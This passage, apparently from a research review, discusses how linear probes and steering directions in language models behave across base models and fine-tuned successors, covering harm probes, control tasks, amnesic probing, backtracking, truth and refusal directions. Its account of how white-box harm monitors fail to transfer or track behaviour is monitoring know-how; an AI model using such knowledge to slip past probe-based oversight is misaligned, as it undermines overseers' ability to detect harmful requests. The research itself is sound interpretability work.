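Real activations don't vary equally in every direction, which could account for the difference. Suppose the old probe scores only the first of two coordinates. The class centres differ by (3, 0) in the base model and by (3, 1.73) in the successor, so the harm direction has rotated by 30°. If the spread is 1 along both axes, the separation is 3.46 with the best new probe and 3 with the old one, or 87% as much, which matches the formula.

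Now let the spread along the second axis be 3. The shift along that axis then helps a new probe only a little. The new probe's separation is √(3² + (1.73/3)²) ≈ 3.06, and the old probe keeps 98% of that separation. In both versions the old probe is exactly as accurate on the successor as on the base model, because the first coordinate hasn't changed. Its share falls below 100% only because a new probe could do better. Tsatsos's results are similar, since in all eight cases new probes trained on the successors scored higher than the base model's probe did on the base model.

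The extra separation is a tentative finding because it rests on four averages, and because two of the chat models were above the prediction and two were below it.

### Harm or alarming words?

A harm probe may be responding to vocabulary. If harmful prompts mention bombs and harmless ones mention cakes, a classifier given only the text can separate them just as well, and the probe's success shows little about what the model has computed. Tsatsos therefore trained text-only baselines on the same prompts. The best baseline used the frequencies of three- to five-character sequences.

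On XSTest this baseline reached an AUC of 0.728, well below the probes' 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench it reached 0.640, while the probes, still trained on XSTest, scored 0.747, 0.669, 0.702 and 0.840, so their advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. For Llama-3.1-8B the two intervals overlap, so it isn't clear that the probe detected anything beyond the words.

The false positives support the same conclusion. At their default threshold, the probes on the base models flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but they flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that merely sound harmful. When Tsatsos applied the same probes to the distilled models, the share of these benign prompts flagged rose to between 38% and 68%.

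A probe can keep its AUC while its false positives rise, because AUC depends only on how the scores rank the prompts. If every score goes up by the same amount, the AUC stays the same but more benign prompts cross the threshold. Thresholds also failed to carry over between datasets. One that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

A probe that still works when transferred to a successor model shows only that the information is still linearly available at that layer, on that distribution of prompts. Tsatsos did not measure how any of the models responded to the prompts and ran no causal test, so a successor whose later layers used the information in the opposite way could have produced the same AUCs.

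A probe's failure to transfer is also hard to interpret. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) describe each input by its angular distances from a fixed set of other inputs, called anchors. This lets them apply one probe to separately trained models whose axes don't match. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, probes that predicted the correct answer averaged an AUC of 0.891 on the model they were trained on and 0.725 on other models. Probes trained on those other models could still predict the answer, so the lower score did not mean that the information was missing.

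Bakker and Louizos also found that ordinary probes lost more accuracy than anchored ones when a model was updated. Tsatsos tested Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 base models with a single distillation recipe, so the results may not hold for every kind of further training.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A powerful enough probe can score well by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a check for this, using probes that predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. Its control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. ELMo did not learn these labels in training, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its label.

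A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. Hewitt and Liang call the difference, here 26.0 points, the probe's selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but less selective.

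*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but criticises Hewitt and Liang's design. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same label. A probe therefore does best on the control task by purely memorising each word's label, which makes the control a poor match for the real task.

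Researchers still use control tasks, and now often design them around a particular shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

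### Removing a property

Control tasks don't test whether the model uses a property. One way to test this is to remove the property from the activations and see whether the model performs worse. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. They trained a linear classifier for a property, projected out the directions it relied on, and repeated this until new classifiers did no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT predicted words from what remained. As a control, they instead removed the same number of random directions.

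| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before removal | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations between words | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (detailed) | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Where a phrase starts | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Where a phrase ends | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

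Probes found phrase boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the more common label. But BERT predicted words slightly better after the boundary information was removed. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt word prediction, although six properties are too few to rule out a relationship. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls representations "epiphenomenal" if they are readable but have no causal connection to a model's outputs.

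That label may be too strong for phrase boundaries. In the experiments in the table, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9% and removing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%, in both cases slightly more than random removal did. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last one, so a null result from one layer doesn't show that the whole network ignores a property.

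The large drops in the table have a different problem. To remove grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues took out 738 directions from activation vectors with only 768 entries, which left very little of each vector for BERT to use. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the study with two methods that distort the activations less than the original method. Mean projection removes one direction per class, which runs from the average activation of all other classes to the average activation of that class. LEACE removes all linear information about a property.

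In a re-run of the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties tested. The apparent reliance on those properties could therefore have come from general damage to the activations. With gentler methods, removing grammatical relations reduced word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5% (mean projection) or 86.8% (LEACE), while removing the same number of random directions left it at about 94%. BERT appears to use grammatical relations, but depends on them far less than the original drop to 7% suggested.

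Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not re-test phrase boundaries because the data were not available. Their criticism, that the method removes too much, does little to weaken the finding that the model showed no reliance on these boundaries. Removing too much should make a model appear more reliant on a property, not less. A more serious limitation is that the procedure removes only linear information, so nonlinear computation in the model might still recover the boundaries.

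### The best detector may be a poor control

Steering provides another test. Even when a direction separates two behaviours perfectly, pushing the activations along it often doesn't switch the model from one behaviour to the other.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied conflicts between the system prompt (the developer's instructions) and the user's request. For example, the system prompt might ask for JSON, a structured data format, while the user asks for plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts. A probe on the activations just before the answer predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy, after balancing the two outcomes.

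A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of each instruction and which side had asked for what reached 80%. This baseline serves the same purpose as Tsatsos's text-only classifier. The probe scored 17 points higher, which is evidence that the activations contain information beyond these features.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then tried to steer the model toward following the system prompt more often, using four of the conflicts. They counted only coherent answers, because under some settings nearly all outputs were repetition loops that could still pass an automatic format check. Without steering, 13.2% of the coherent answers followed the system prompt. Steering along the direction that best separated the outcomes raised this to only 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. Steering along the mean of four separate probes, one for each conflict, raised it to 53.0%.

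The experiment shows that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its direction will steer. It doesn't show that probes are useless for steering, because the mean consists of probe directions. The evidence comes from one model and from conflicts about format and style. In two of the eight combinations of conflict and system instruction, even the best direction had little effect.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give a mathematical reason why the best detector can differ from the best control. Let Δμ be the difference between the mean activations of two classes, and let Σ be the covariance within each class, which describes how individual inputs scatter around their class mean. If the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the best linear detector is

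w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

The factor Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to coordinates with little scatter. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ by 2 on average in the first coordinate and by 0.2 in the second, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. If the coordinates vary independently, w = (2/2², 0.2/0.1²) = (0.5, 20). The detector relies mostly on the second coordinate, where the difference is smaller but more consistent.

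If the network's own reader uses the first coordinate, steering along w will barely affect it. A step of length 1 along w changes the first coordinate by 0.025, while an equal step along Δμ changes it by 0.995. The two directions are 83° apart, although both come from the same two classes of prompts. A reader that used the second coordinate would respond more strongly to w, so we can't tell from the formula alone which direction steers better.

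Sadeghi and Becker used three instruction-tuned models from different families to compare directions ranging from strongly adjusted detectors to the plain difference of means. They set the strength of each direction so that all of them disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness, the best detectors had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.97, but they changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did.

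The gap was smaller for sentiment, where the best detector steered about as well as the difference of means. Directions between the two steered better than either, but this advantage mostly disappeared when the same texts were used for both probing and steering. Still, in every main comparison, the directions that steered best were closer to the difference of means than the best detectors were.

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, found the same kind of gap in a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. A probe predicted almost perfectly whether the model was about to run code or continue reasoning. Steering along the probe's direction to discourage tool use left an average of 1.235 tool calls per maths problem, while steering along a difference of means left 0.235.

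Reading a concept may also carry over between models more easily than controlling it. Sadeghi and Becker translated directions from one model's activation space to another's, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. The translated detectors kept 81% to 91% of the receiving model's own above-chance AUC. The translated differences of means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. In 11 of 12 comparisons, they kept a smaller share than the detectors did. The two percentages measure different things, and part of the loss may come from the maps. The models were also trained separately, so the gap could be smaller between a base model and its successor.

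### Does the angle between detection and control matter?

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between a direction that detects a behaviour and one that controls it. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small chat model from Google. The angle was 0° for one behaviour and about 83° for another, though both figures are easy to misinterpret.

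The 0° case concerns output format. When asked for JSON, the model wraps it in markers that label it as code. Galeone and colleagues used the model's output weights to compute a direction that favours an opening brace over such a marker. This direction predicted whether the markers would appear, and adding it to the activations removed them every time. The angle is 0° because the same vector both detects the markers and removes them. When they computed a detector from activations instead, it was nearly perpendicular to that vector.

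In the 83° case, the model often invents an answer when asked for the capital of Norlandia, a country that doesn't exist. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a probe could perfectly separate invented names from real ones. Galeone and colleagues used the output weights to compute a detection direction, which favours cautious openings such as "Unfortunately", and a control direction, which favours refusals. The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83°.

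Such a small cosine is normal in a space with thousands of dimensions, where almost any two directions are close to perpendicular. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. Even two directions that both separated real names from invented ones had a cosine of only 0.11. The angle also failed to predict behaviour. Llama 3.2 1B had a similar angle, with a cosine of 0.20, but refused every question about invented names. Galeone and colleagues conclude that we can't tell from the angle how steerable a behaviour is.

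The steering experiments are more informative. Adding the detection direction from the output weights reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. A difference-of-means direction computed from activations separated the names perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

They also tried rotating the detection direction by 15° towards the control direction. On a new set of questions, using the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions. They did not try the unrotated direction on the same questions, so it is unclear how much the rotation contributed. In an earlier trial with 20 invented names, the refusal rate was 85% with the unrotated direction and 90% with the rotated one, a difference of one answer.

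Comparing only the directions in a base model and its successor can miss a change between them. The cosine between the detection and control directions was 0.1197 in Gemma's base model and 0.1200 in the chat model. But real names scored higher than invented ones on the detection direction in the base model, and lower in the chat model. The directions hardly moved because they came from the output weights. The activations' positions along them changed, which is a change in the writers.

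### When removal and steering disagree

A direction can matter to a computation even when moving activations along it does not change the answer. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), Ding and Zhang asked models cause-and-effect questions with prompts that contradict common sense, such as one stating that smoking prevents lung cancer. Across eight models, a probe recovered the answer that the prompt supports at least 96.9% of the time, but the models' own yes-or-no answers were correct only 35% to 52.5% of the time.

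Ding and Zhang used 30 pairs of prompts to test whether Qwen2.5-7B used the direction behind this signal. The prompts agreed with common sense, and those in each pair differed only in which event was the cause. Removing the direction eliminated 96% of the difference between the model's next-token predictions for the two prompts in a pair, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But on the questions that contradict common sense, shifting the activations along the same direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

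Replacing the whole activation vector at the last token with one from a matching question that agrees with common sense worked better, correcting 57% of the 42 answers the model had got wrong. The replacement took place at layer 27 of 28, however, where the vector may already contain much of the final answer, so the experiment doesn't identify which part of the vector was needed for the correction.

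The removal and steering tests also used different questions, so their results are hard to compare directly. The direction may contribute to the answer together with other signals, and shifting it alone may not be enough to outweigh them. A failed attempt to steer along a probe's direction therefore doesn't prove that the model makes no use of the concept.

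## Has a preserved direction been seen to take on a new effect?

Researchers can test whether further training changed a direction's effect by adding the same direction to a base model and to its successor. The clearest reported change concerns backtracking, a behavior of reasoning models. Adding a direction from the base model makes the successor backtrack but has no such effect in the base model. The direction for truth kept its effect, while for refusal the successor seems to use a different direction.

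### Two models, two directions

A direction can come from either model and go into either model, which gives four experiments. Suppose a single linear reader controls the behaviour, with weights r in the base model and r′ in the successor. Let v and v′ be the directions that researchers extract from the two models. Adding a direction then changes the reader's output by these amounts:

| | Added to the base model | Added to the successor |
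|---|---|---|
| Base model's direction | r·v | r′·v |
| Successor's direction | r·v′ | r′·v′ |

If training changes only the reader, v and v′ are identical, so the two rows match, but the two columns differ. If the direction moves and the reader rotates with it, each model responds most strongly to its own direction. If nothing relevant changes, all four numbers agree.

Real readers are not linear, so steering results can differ between the base model and its successor even when the reader is the same. Suppose a reader does nothing until the strength of the direction passes 4, and the strength is usually 0 in the base model and 3 in the successor. Adding 2 raises the strength to 2 in the base model, where the reader still does nothing, and to 5 in the successor, where it responds. Training has changed the writers, which now keep the strength close to the threshold, but the steering results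 look as if the reader had changed.

### A direction that triggers backtracking in only one model

Reasoning models write out long solutions before answering, and they sometimes abandon one approach for another. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) calls this backtracking. Backtracking was more common in five models distilled from R1 than in five ordinary models.

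Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of backtracking in Llama-3.1-8B and the reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it by distillation, one of the pairs in Tsatsos's probe experiments. The reasoning model solved 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where the reasoning model backtracked. Both models then processed these solutions. For each model, Ward and colleagues averaged the layer-10 activations 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually around the start of the preceding sentence, and subtracted the average over the whole dataset to get one vector.

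The two vectors have a cosine of about 0.74, an angle of 42°. That is far higher than for unrelated directions, so the two models clearly represent something similar at these points. Steering gave the following results:

| | Added to the base model | Added to the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's vector | no backtracking | more backtracking |
| Reasoning model's vector | no backtracking | more backtracking |

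The base model's vector worked about as well in the reasoning model as the reasoning model's own. Vectors from either source had different effects in the two models, which is what we would expect if training had changed only how the model uses the direction.

A vector could produce this result simply by making the word "wait" more likely. To check for this, Ward and colleagues multiplied the vectors by the models' output weights, which shows which words each vector directly makes more likely. The base model's layer-10 vector did not directly promote backtracking words. Vectors from later layers did, but they were worse at inducing backtracking. The layer-10 vector therefore seems to act through some intermediate computation.

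### How strong is the backtracking result?

The steering experiments measure backtracking by the share of words that are "wait" or "hmm", which is a rough proxy. GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences flagged by the keyword method as backtracking without steering, and about 48% at the two highest steering strengths tested. Ward and colleagues read flagged sentences themselves and accepted about 83%. Some of the measured increase may still be extra "waits" with no change of approach. The proxy could also miss cases where a base model reconsiders its answer using different words.

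Random noise also raised the "wait" count in the reasoning model, and the text apparently stayed coherent. This fits the threshold example, since many kinds of disturbance might make a model backtrack if it is already close to doing so. But the backtracking vector had a clearly larger effect than noise, so the direction matters as well.

Noise is a weak control because a vector can have a larger effect than a random direction without being specific to its task. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a vector meant to make a Qwen model perform one particular task had a normalised effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random direction and 0.612 to 0.665 for three structured comparison directions. In a Llama model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.824, and no comparison direction exceeded 0.085. Ward and colleagues also tried vectors from sentences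 that make deductions or set up the problem, and both induced less backtracking than the backtracking vector, which makes their result harder to dismiss.

A more serious problem is that the direction predicts backtracking poorly. It is active across much of the reasoning model's text, often with no backtracking nearby, and the model sometimes backtracks when the direction is inactive. Steering along it induces backtracking at moderate strengths but not at small ones. Ward and colleagues suspect that several signals jointly trigger backtracking and that they have found one of them. Their experiments show that amplifying the direction can cause backtracking, but not how much the direction contributes when the model backtracks on its own. An ablation could help establish that.

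We also don't know what the direction represents. The title says that fine-tuning "repurposes" a representation, but the experiments show only that the direction doesn't cause backtracking in the base model. It may have some other effect there or no effect at all.

One candidate is the direction representing a model's confidence in its work. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) interrupted three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models whenever they proposed an answer and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 9. They took the difference in mean activations between high and low ratings as the confidence direction. They then steered each model both ways along it, just after a proposed answer, and measured the probability that the next word would be one like "Wait" or "But". This probability differed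 by 59 to 74 percentage points between the two ways of steering, depending on the model. A direction fitted to whether the models actually stopped or continued produced a difference of 56 to 81 points.

The reverse test largely failed. The stop-or-continue direction moved the confidence ratings by only 0.6 to 1.2 points between its two settings, while the confidence direction moved them by 4.3 to 6.1. Confidence thus seems to influence backtracking rather than being the same thing. A base model could represent low confidence without backtracking in response, which would explain Ward's four results. But Cheng and colleagues worked with reasoning models, so it remains a guess that Ward's direction encodes confidence.

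### Does the result hold for other reasoning models?

Ward and colleagues studied one pair of models. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared nine pairs, including that one, and found that whether a preserved direction takes on a new effect depends on the training method.

Venhoff and colleagues built a hybrid for each pair of base and reasoning models. The base model writes the solution, and the hybrid adds a vector to its activations wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token. There are 5 to 15 vectors, one for each kind of reasoning step, and the reasoning model's activations determine which one to add. The researchers had optimised these vectors inside the base model so that it would predict the reasoning model's tokens.

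In four pairs where the reasoning model was trained only by reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap in maths accuracy between the base and reasoning models, while steering roughly 5% to 12% of the tokens. When Venhoff and colleagues substituted random vectors of the same length in two of these pairs, the hybrid did worse than the unsteered base model. The base model already responds usefully to the directions but can't activate them at the right moment. This suggests that training changed the components that write the directions, whereas Ward's result suggests that it changed the components that read them. However, the vectors came from optimisation, so the base model may never produce them on its own.

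The hybrids closed only 11% of the gap on average for four distilled successors. For Ward's pair, the recovery on three sets of maths problems was −3.4%, 1.2% and −5.5%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that distillation teaches new mechanisms, although they acknowledge that their optimisation may have missed suitable vectors. By contrast, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* describes supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning as repurposing features the base model already has.

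Some of this disagreement is about terminology. If distillation adds a downstream component that uses an existing direction, Ward and colleagues would call the direction repurposed, while Venhoff and colleagues could call the component a new mechanism. Both studies find that the base Llama model does not respond the way the distilled model does.

### Truth kept its direction and its effect

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the best comparison case in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They extracted a truth direction from each of three models: Llama-3.1-8B, a supervised fine-tune of it called Tulu 3 SFT, and Meta's own chat version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used simple statements about six topics, including cities, animals and inventors. For each topic, they computed the direction from the other five and tested it on that topic.

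Probes built from the base model's direction classified the successors' activations about as well as probes built from the successors themselves, with differences ranging from −2.3 to +3.8 percentage points. Du and colleagues also steered the models with both directions.

They gave each model four labelled examples and a new statement, and measured P, the probability of answering "TRUE" minus the probability of answering "FALSE". For false statements, the effect of steering is

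(P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

For false statements, a score of 0 means no change and 1 means the model puts all its probability on "TRUE". If steering moves P from −0.9 to 0.8, the score is 1.7/1.9, or 0.89. For true statements, the score measures movement towards "FALSE" in the same way.

In the Instruct model, the model's own direction scored 0.62 to 0.88 across the six topics, and the base model's direction scored 0.66 to 0.90. The two scores differed by at most 0.04 on each topic. In the base model, the base direction scored 0.61 to 0.83. When Du and colleagues steered the Instruct model with either model's direction, it answered "TRUE" to the claim that Paris is in China with a probability of 0.94. Mistral-7B and its chat version gave similar results.

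This is good evidence that post-training preserved both the truth direction and one of its uses. That use is narrow, because the model only has to label a statement after seeing four examples. The task doesn't test whether the direction affects what the model asserts in conversation, which is closer to what people mean by honesty.

### Refusal moved to a different direction

The same study found a different pattern for refusal. Du and colleagues computed refusal directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then added these directions to the models' activations on 100 other harmless prompts. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

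| Model | Refusals without steering | With the model's own direction | With the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 1% | 59% | 59% |
| Tulu 3 SFT | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma-2-9B chat | 2% | 75% | 9% |

The Instruct model refuses every harmless prompt when steered along its own direction, but only 8% of them when steered along the base model's. The cosine similarity between the two directions is also very low. In the two-by-two design, this looks like a direction that has moved rather than a preserved direction that has taken on a new effect.

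Tulu 3 SFT's refusal direction also has a very low cosine with the base model's, yet the base direction makes it refuse 85% of harmless prompts. The same vector produces only 8% refusal in the Instruct model, so the low rate there isn't simply because the vector is too short to have an effect. Du and colleagues suggest that Tulu 3 SFT may be more prone to refuse in general, and that later preference training may have made the Instruct model less so. But Tulu 3 SFT is a separate fine-tune, not an earlier stage of the Instruct model, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of preference training.

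The directions may also represent different things. Du and colleagues chose the most effective layer and token position for each model. For Llama, they used the fourth-last token in the base model and the last token in the Instruct model, with different prompt templates. That difference could matter, since Zhao and colleagues found harm and refusal at different tokens. Position can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen and Gemma directions came from the last token in both the base and instruct models and still transferred poorly.

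*Steering Awareness* (2025), which fine-tunes a model to detect when someone has steered its activations, reports another failed transfer. A fitted map predicts how an injected vector will change later activations about equally well in the base and fine-tuned models, with cosines of 0.79 and 0.83. Inserting the change predicted for the fine-tuned model triggers detection in that model, but inserting the change predicted for the base model does not. The paper concludes that fine-tuning redirected an existing pathway. The similar cosines are weak support for that conclusion, because two different pathways could be equally predictable.

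Some base-model directions trigger refusals in a chat model. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to find features in the base version of Gemma 2 that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name feature in the 2-billion-parameter chat model made the model decline almost every question, even those about well-known people. Chat training had taught this model to decline questions it can't answer, so this base-model direction now helps control a behaviour that fine-tuning encouraged. This is a second candidate for a preserved direction with a new effect, but the experiment alone doesn't show how the feature would affect the base model's answers.

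### Moving whole activations between models

Du and colleagues studied factual knowledge with activation patching. They took pairs such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and inserted activations from the true statement while a model judged the false one. Within each Llama model, the layers and tokens where this pushed the answer towards "TRUE" were almost the same before and after post-training, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher.

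Du and colleagues then patched activations between models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the successor, but those from the successor often failed in the base model. The successor can evidently still use the base model's representations of facts, but it also produces representations that the base model can't use. Since patching moves the whole vector, we can't tell which part of it the base model couldn't use, or whether that part concerns the fact at all. They present these results as heat maps without success rates, so it is also hard to say how often the patches failed.

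Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, use patching to separate changes in the components that write representations from changes in those that read them more directly. While a transformer generates an answer, its attention modules look up stored vectors for all earlier tokens, known as the key-value cache. They had a base model generate its answer using the cache of its fine-tuned successor, and the successor generate its answer using the base model's cache. They did this for three models, each fine-tuned on 12 tasks.

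When a successor had learned to always answer in German or to refuse everything, giving its prompt cache to the base model generally transferred the behaviour, and giving the successor the base model's cache mostly removed it. The base model could already produce the behaviour once it received the right representations, so the change was in what the model stores in the cache while it processes the prompt. For skills such as extracting records in JSON format or parsing sentences, the successor's cache did little for the base model, and the successor could mostly perform the task without its own prompt cache, so the change was in the computation that produces the answer.

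Loos and Eberle compare the first kind of fine-tuning to learned steering. They mostly used a light form of fine-tuning that adds small adjustments to the weights. With higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, the successors relied less on their cache, so the share of changes due to writers may be smaller in commercial chat models.

### Recovering facts that fine-tuning made harder to reach

A model can also retain information but lose access to it. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) fine-tuned three base models on short factual questions, such as where a person was born. They prepared seven training sets for each model, with the share of facts the model didn't already know ranging from 0% to 100% across the sets. The more unknown facts a model trained on, the worse it did on other questions.

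They then used sparse autoencoders to find features in the middle layer whose strength rose or fell steadily with the share of unknown facts. Steering along a single feature restored part of the lost accuracy:

| Model | Trained on unknown facts | Same model, best feature steered | Trained on known facts | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 39% |
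| Gemma 2 9B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 36.0% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.7% | 21.9% | 31.9% | 38% |

For the leading features, the model trained on known facts also gave 72% to 87% of the newly correct answers. The gains also appeared on a separate test set. Steering along features that had shown no trend mostly lowered accuracy. Dimakopoulos and colleagues infer that fine-tuning had disrupted access to these facts without erasing them.

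Better guessing could explain some of the recovery. Many of the regained answers were countries or capitals, and for one Llama feature 57% of them were countries of origin. Questions of this kind have a few very common answers, so steering towards those answers could raise accuracy without restoring recall of any particular fact. The model trained on known facts might get the same questions right for the same reason.

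Steering also probably doesn't reverse what fine-tuning did. In Llama and Mistral, Dimakopoulos and colleagues got their best result, a rise in accuracy, by further weakening a feature that training on unknown facts had already weakened. The steering vectors were 1.9 to 4.1 times as long as the average shift between the models trained on known and unknown facts. Dimakopoulos and colleagues recognise that the steered model ends up in a state unlike either of the others, and they don't claim to have found the mechanism of forgetting. They steered only the fine-tuned models, so their results can't show whether the same features had a different effect in the base models.

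### Which changes do these cases support?

| Case | Best-supported change | What the evidence can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking after distillation | a reader that newly responds to an old direction | the same reader, with the successor closer to its threshold |
| Reasoning after reinforcement learning | writers that activate existing directions at better times | optimised vectors that the base model never produces itself |
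| Judging statements as true or false | no change in the direction or in this use of it | a changed role in the model's own assertions |
| Refusal in Llama-Instruct | a different direction | two directions that encode different concepts |
| Forgotten facts | lost access to retained facts | better guessing of common answers |

The backtracking result comes closest to showing a preserved direction with a new effect. The most natural explanation is that later parts of the network use the direction differently, but this has not been confirmed. Backtracking is also not a value-relevant concept. Truth is much closer to being one, but Du and colleagues tested only one use of the truth direction and found that it was preserved. For harm, the equivalent question is whether a successor model can still recognise a harmful request when doing so no longer leads it to refuse.

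## Can a model recognise harm without acting on it?

Experiments on chat models suggest that a model can recognise harm without acting on it. A well-behaved model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so an internal signal that separates the two kinds of request might represent either the harm or the coming refusal. The model's mistakes can help distinguish these possibilities, so Zhao and colleagues collected harmful instructions that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. None of the instructions was designed to trick the model.

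### What do the activations group by?

For comparison, they used instructions that the model had handled correctly, which gave them one cluster of activation vectors for refused harmful instructions and another for accepted harmless ones. They then checked which cluster each mishandled instruction was closer to, both at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later. The model has processed the entire instruction by the first position, so the formatting tokens add nothing about what the user wants.

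| Mistake | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction, accepted | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| Harmless instruction, refused | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

The mistakes thus group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by refusal at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also looked at neighbouring tokens and found that the last token of the instruction was the only one where both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in every model they tested.

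They also point out another possible explanation for the right-hand column. The activations at the end of the prompt might still represent harm, but incorrectly. If the model misjudged a harmful request as harmless and answered it, that request's activations would group with those of harmless requests, which would look exactly like grouping by refusal. They needed to intervene to decide between these explanations.

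Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. They report a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two in Llama 2. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that, in a multilingual model, the change in activations that accompanies refusal had a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at every layer. Such small cosines are only weak evidence for two separate concepts, as with the detection and control directions in Gemma.

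In steering experiments, adding either direction made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests. This result also doesn't immediately settle the matter, because we would expect it whether one direction makes the model treat the request as harmful and the other triggers the refusal itself, or both do the same thing.

### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues separated the two directions by describing a request to the model and asking whether it could cause harm, rather than asking the model to carry it out. The model had to answer "Certainly", which usually begins a helpful answer, if the request could cause harm, and "No", which usually begins a refusal, if it could not.

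If a direction only makes refusal words more likely, it should push the answer towards "No" whatever the request. If it represents harm, it should push the answer towards "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues illustrate the outcomes with a cake and a bomb:

| Request in the question | No steering | Steering along the harm direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
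| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

Adding the harm direction makes the model decline an ordinary request, but answer "Certainly" when asked whether the request is harmful. A fixed preference for certain words can't explain both effects, but a change in the model's estimate of the request's harmfulness can.

One remaining possibility is that the direction makes the model say "Certainly" to any yes-or-no question and causes refusals in some other way. Asking the model an unrelated question, such as whether the request mentions food, would help rule this out.

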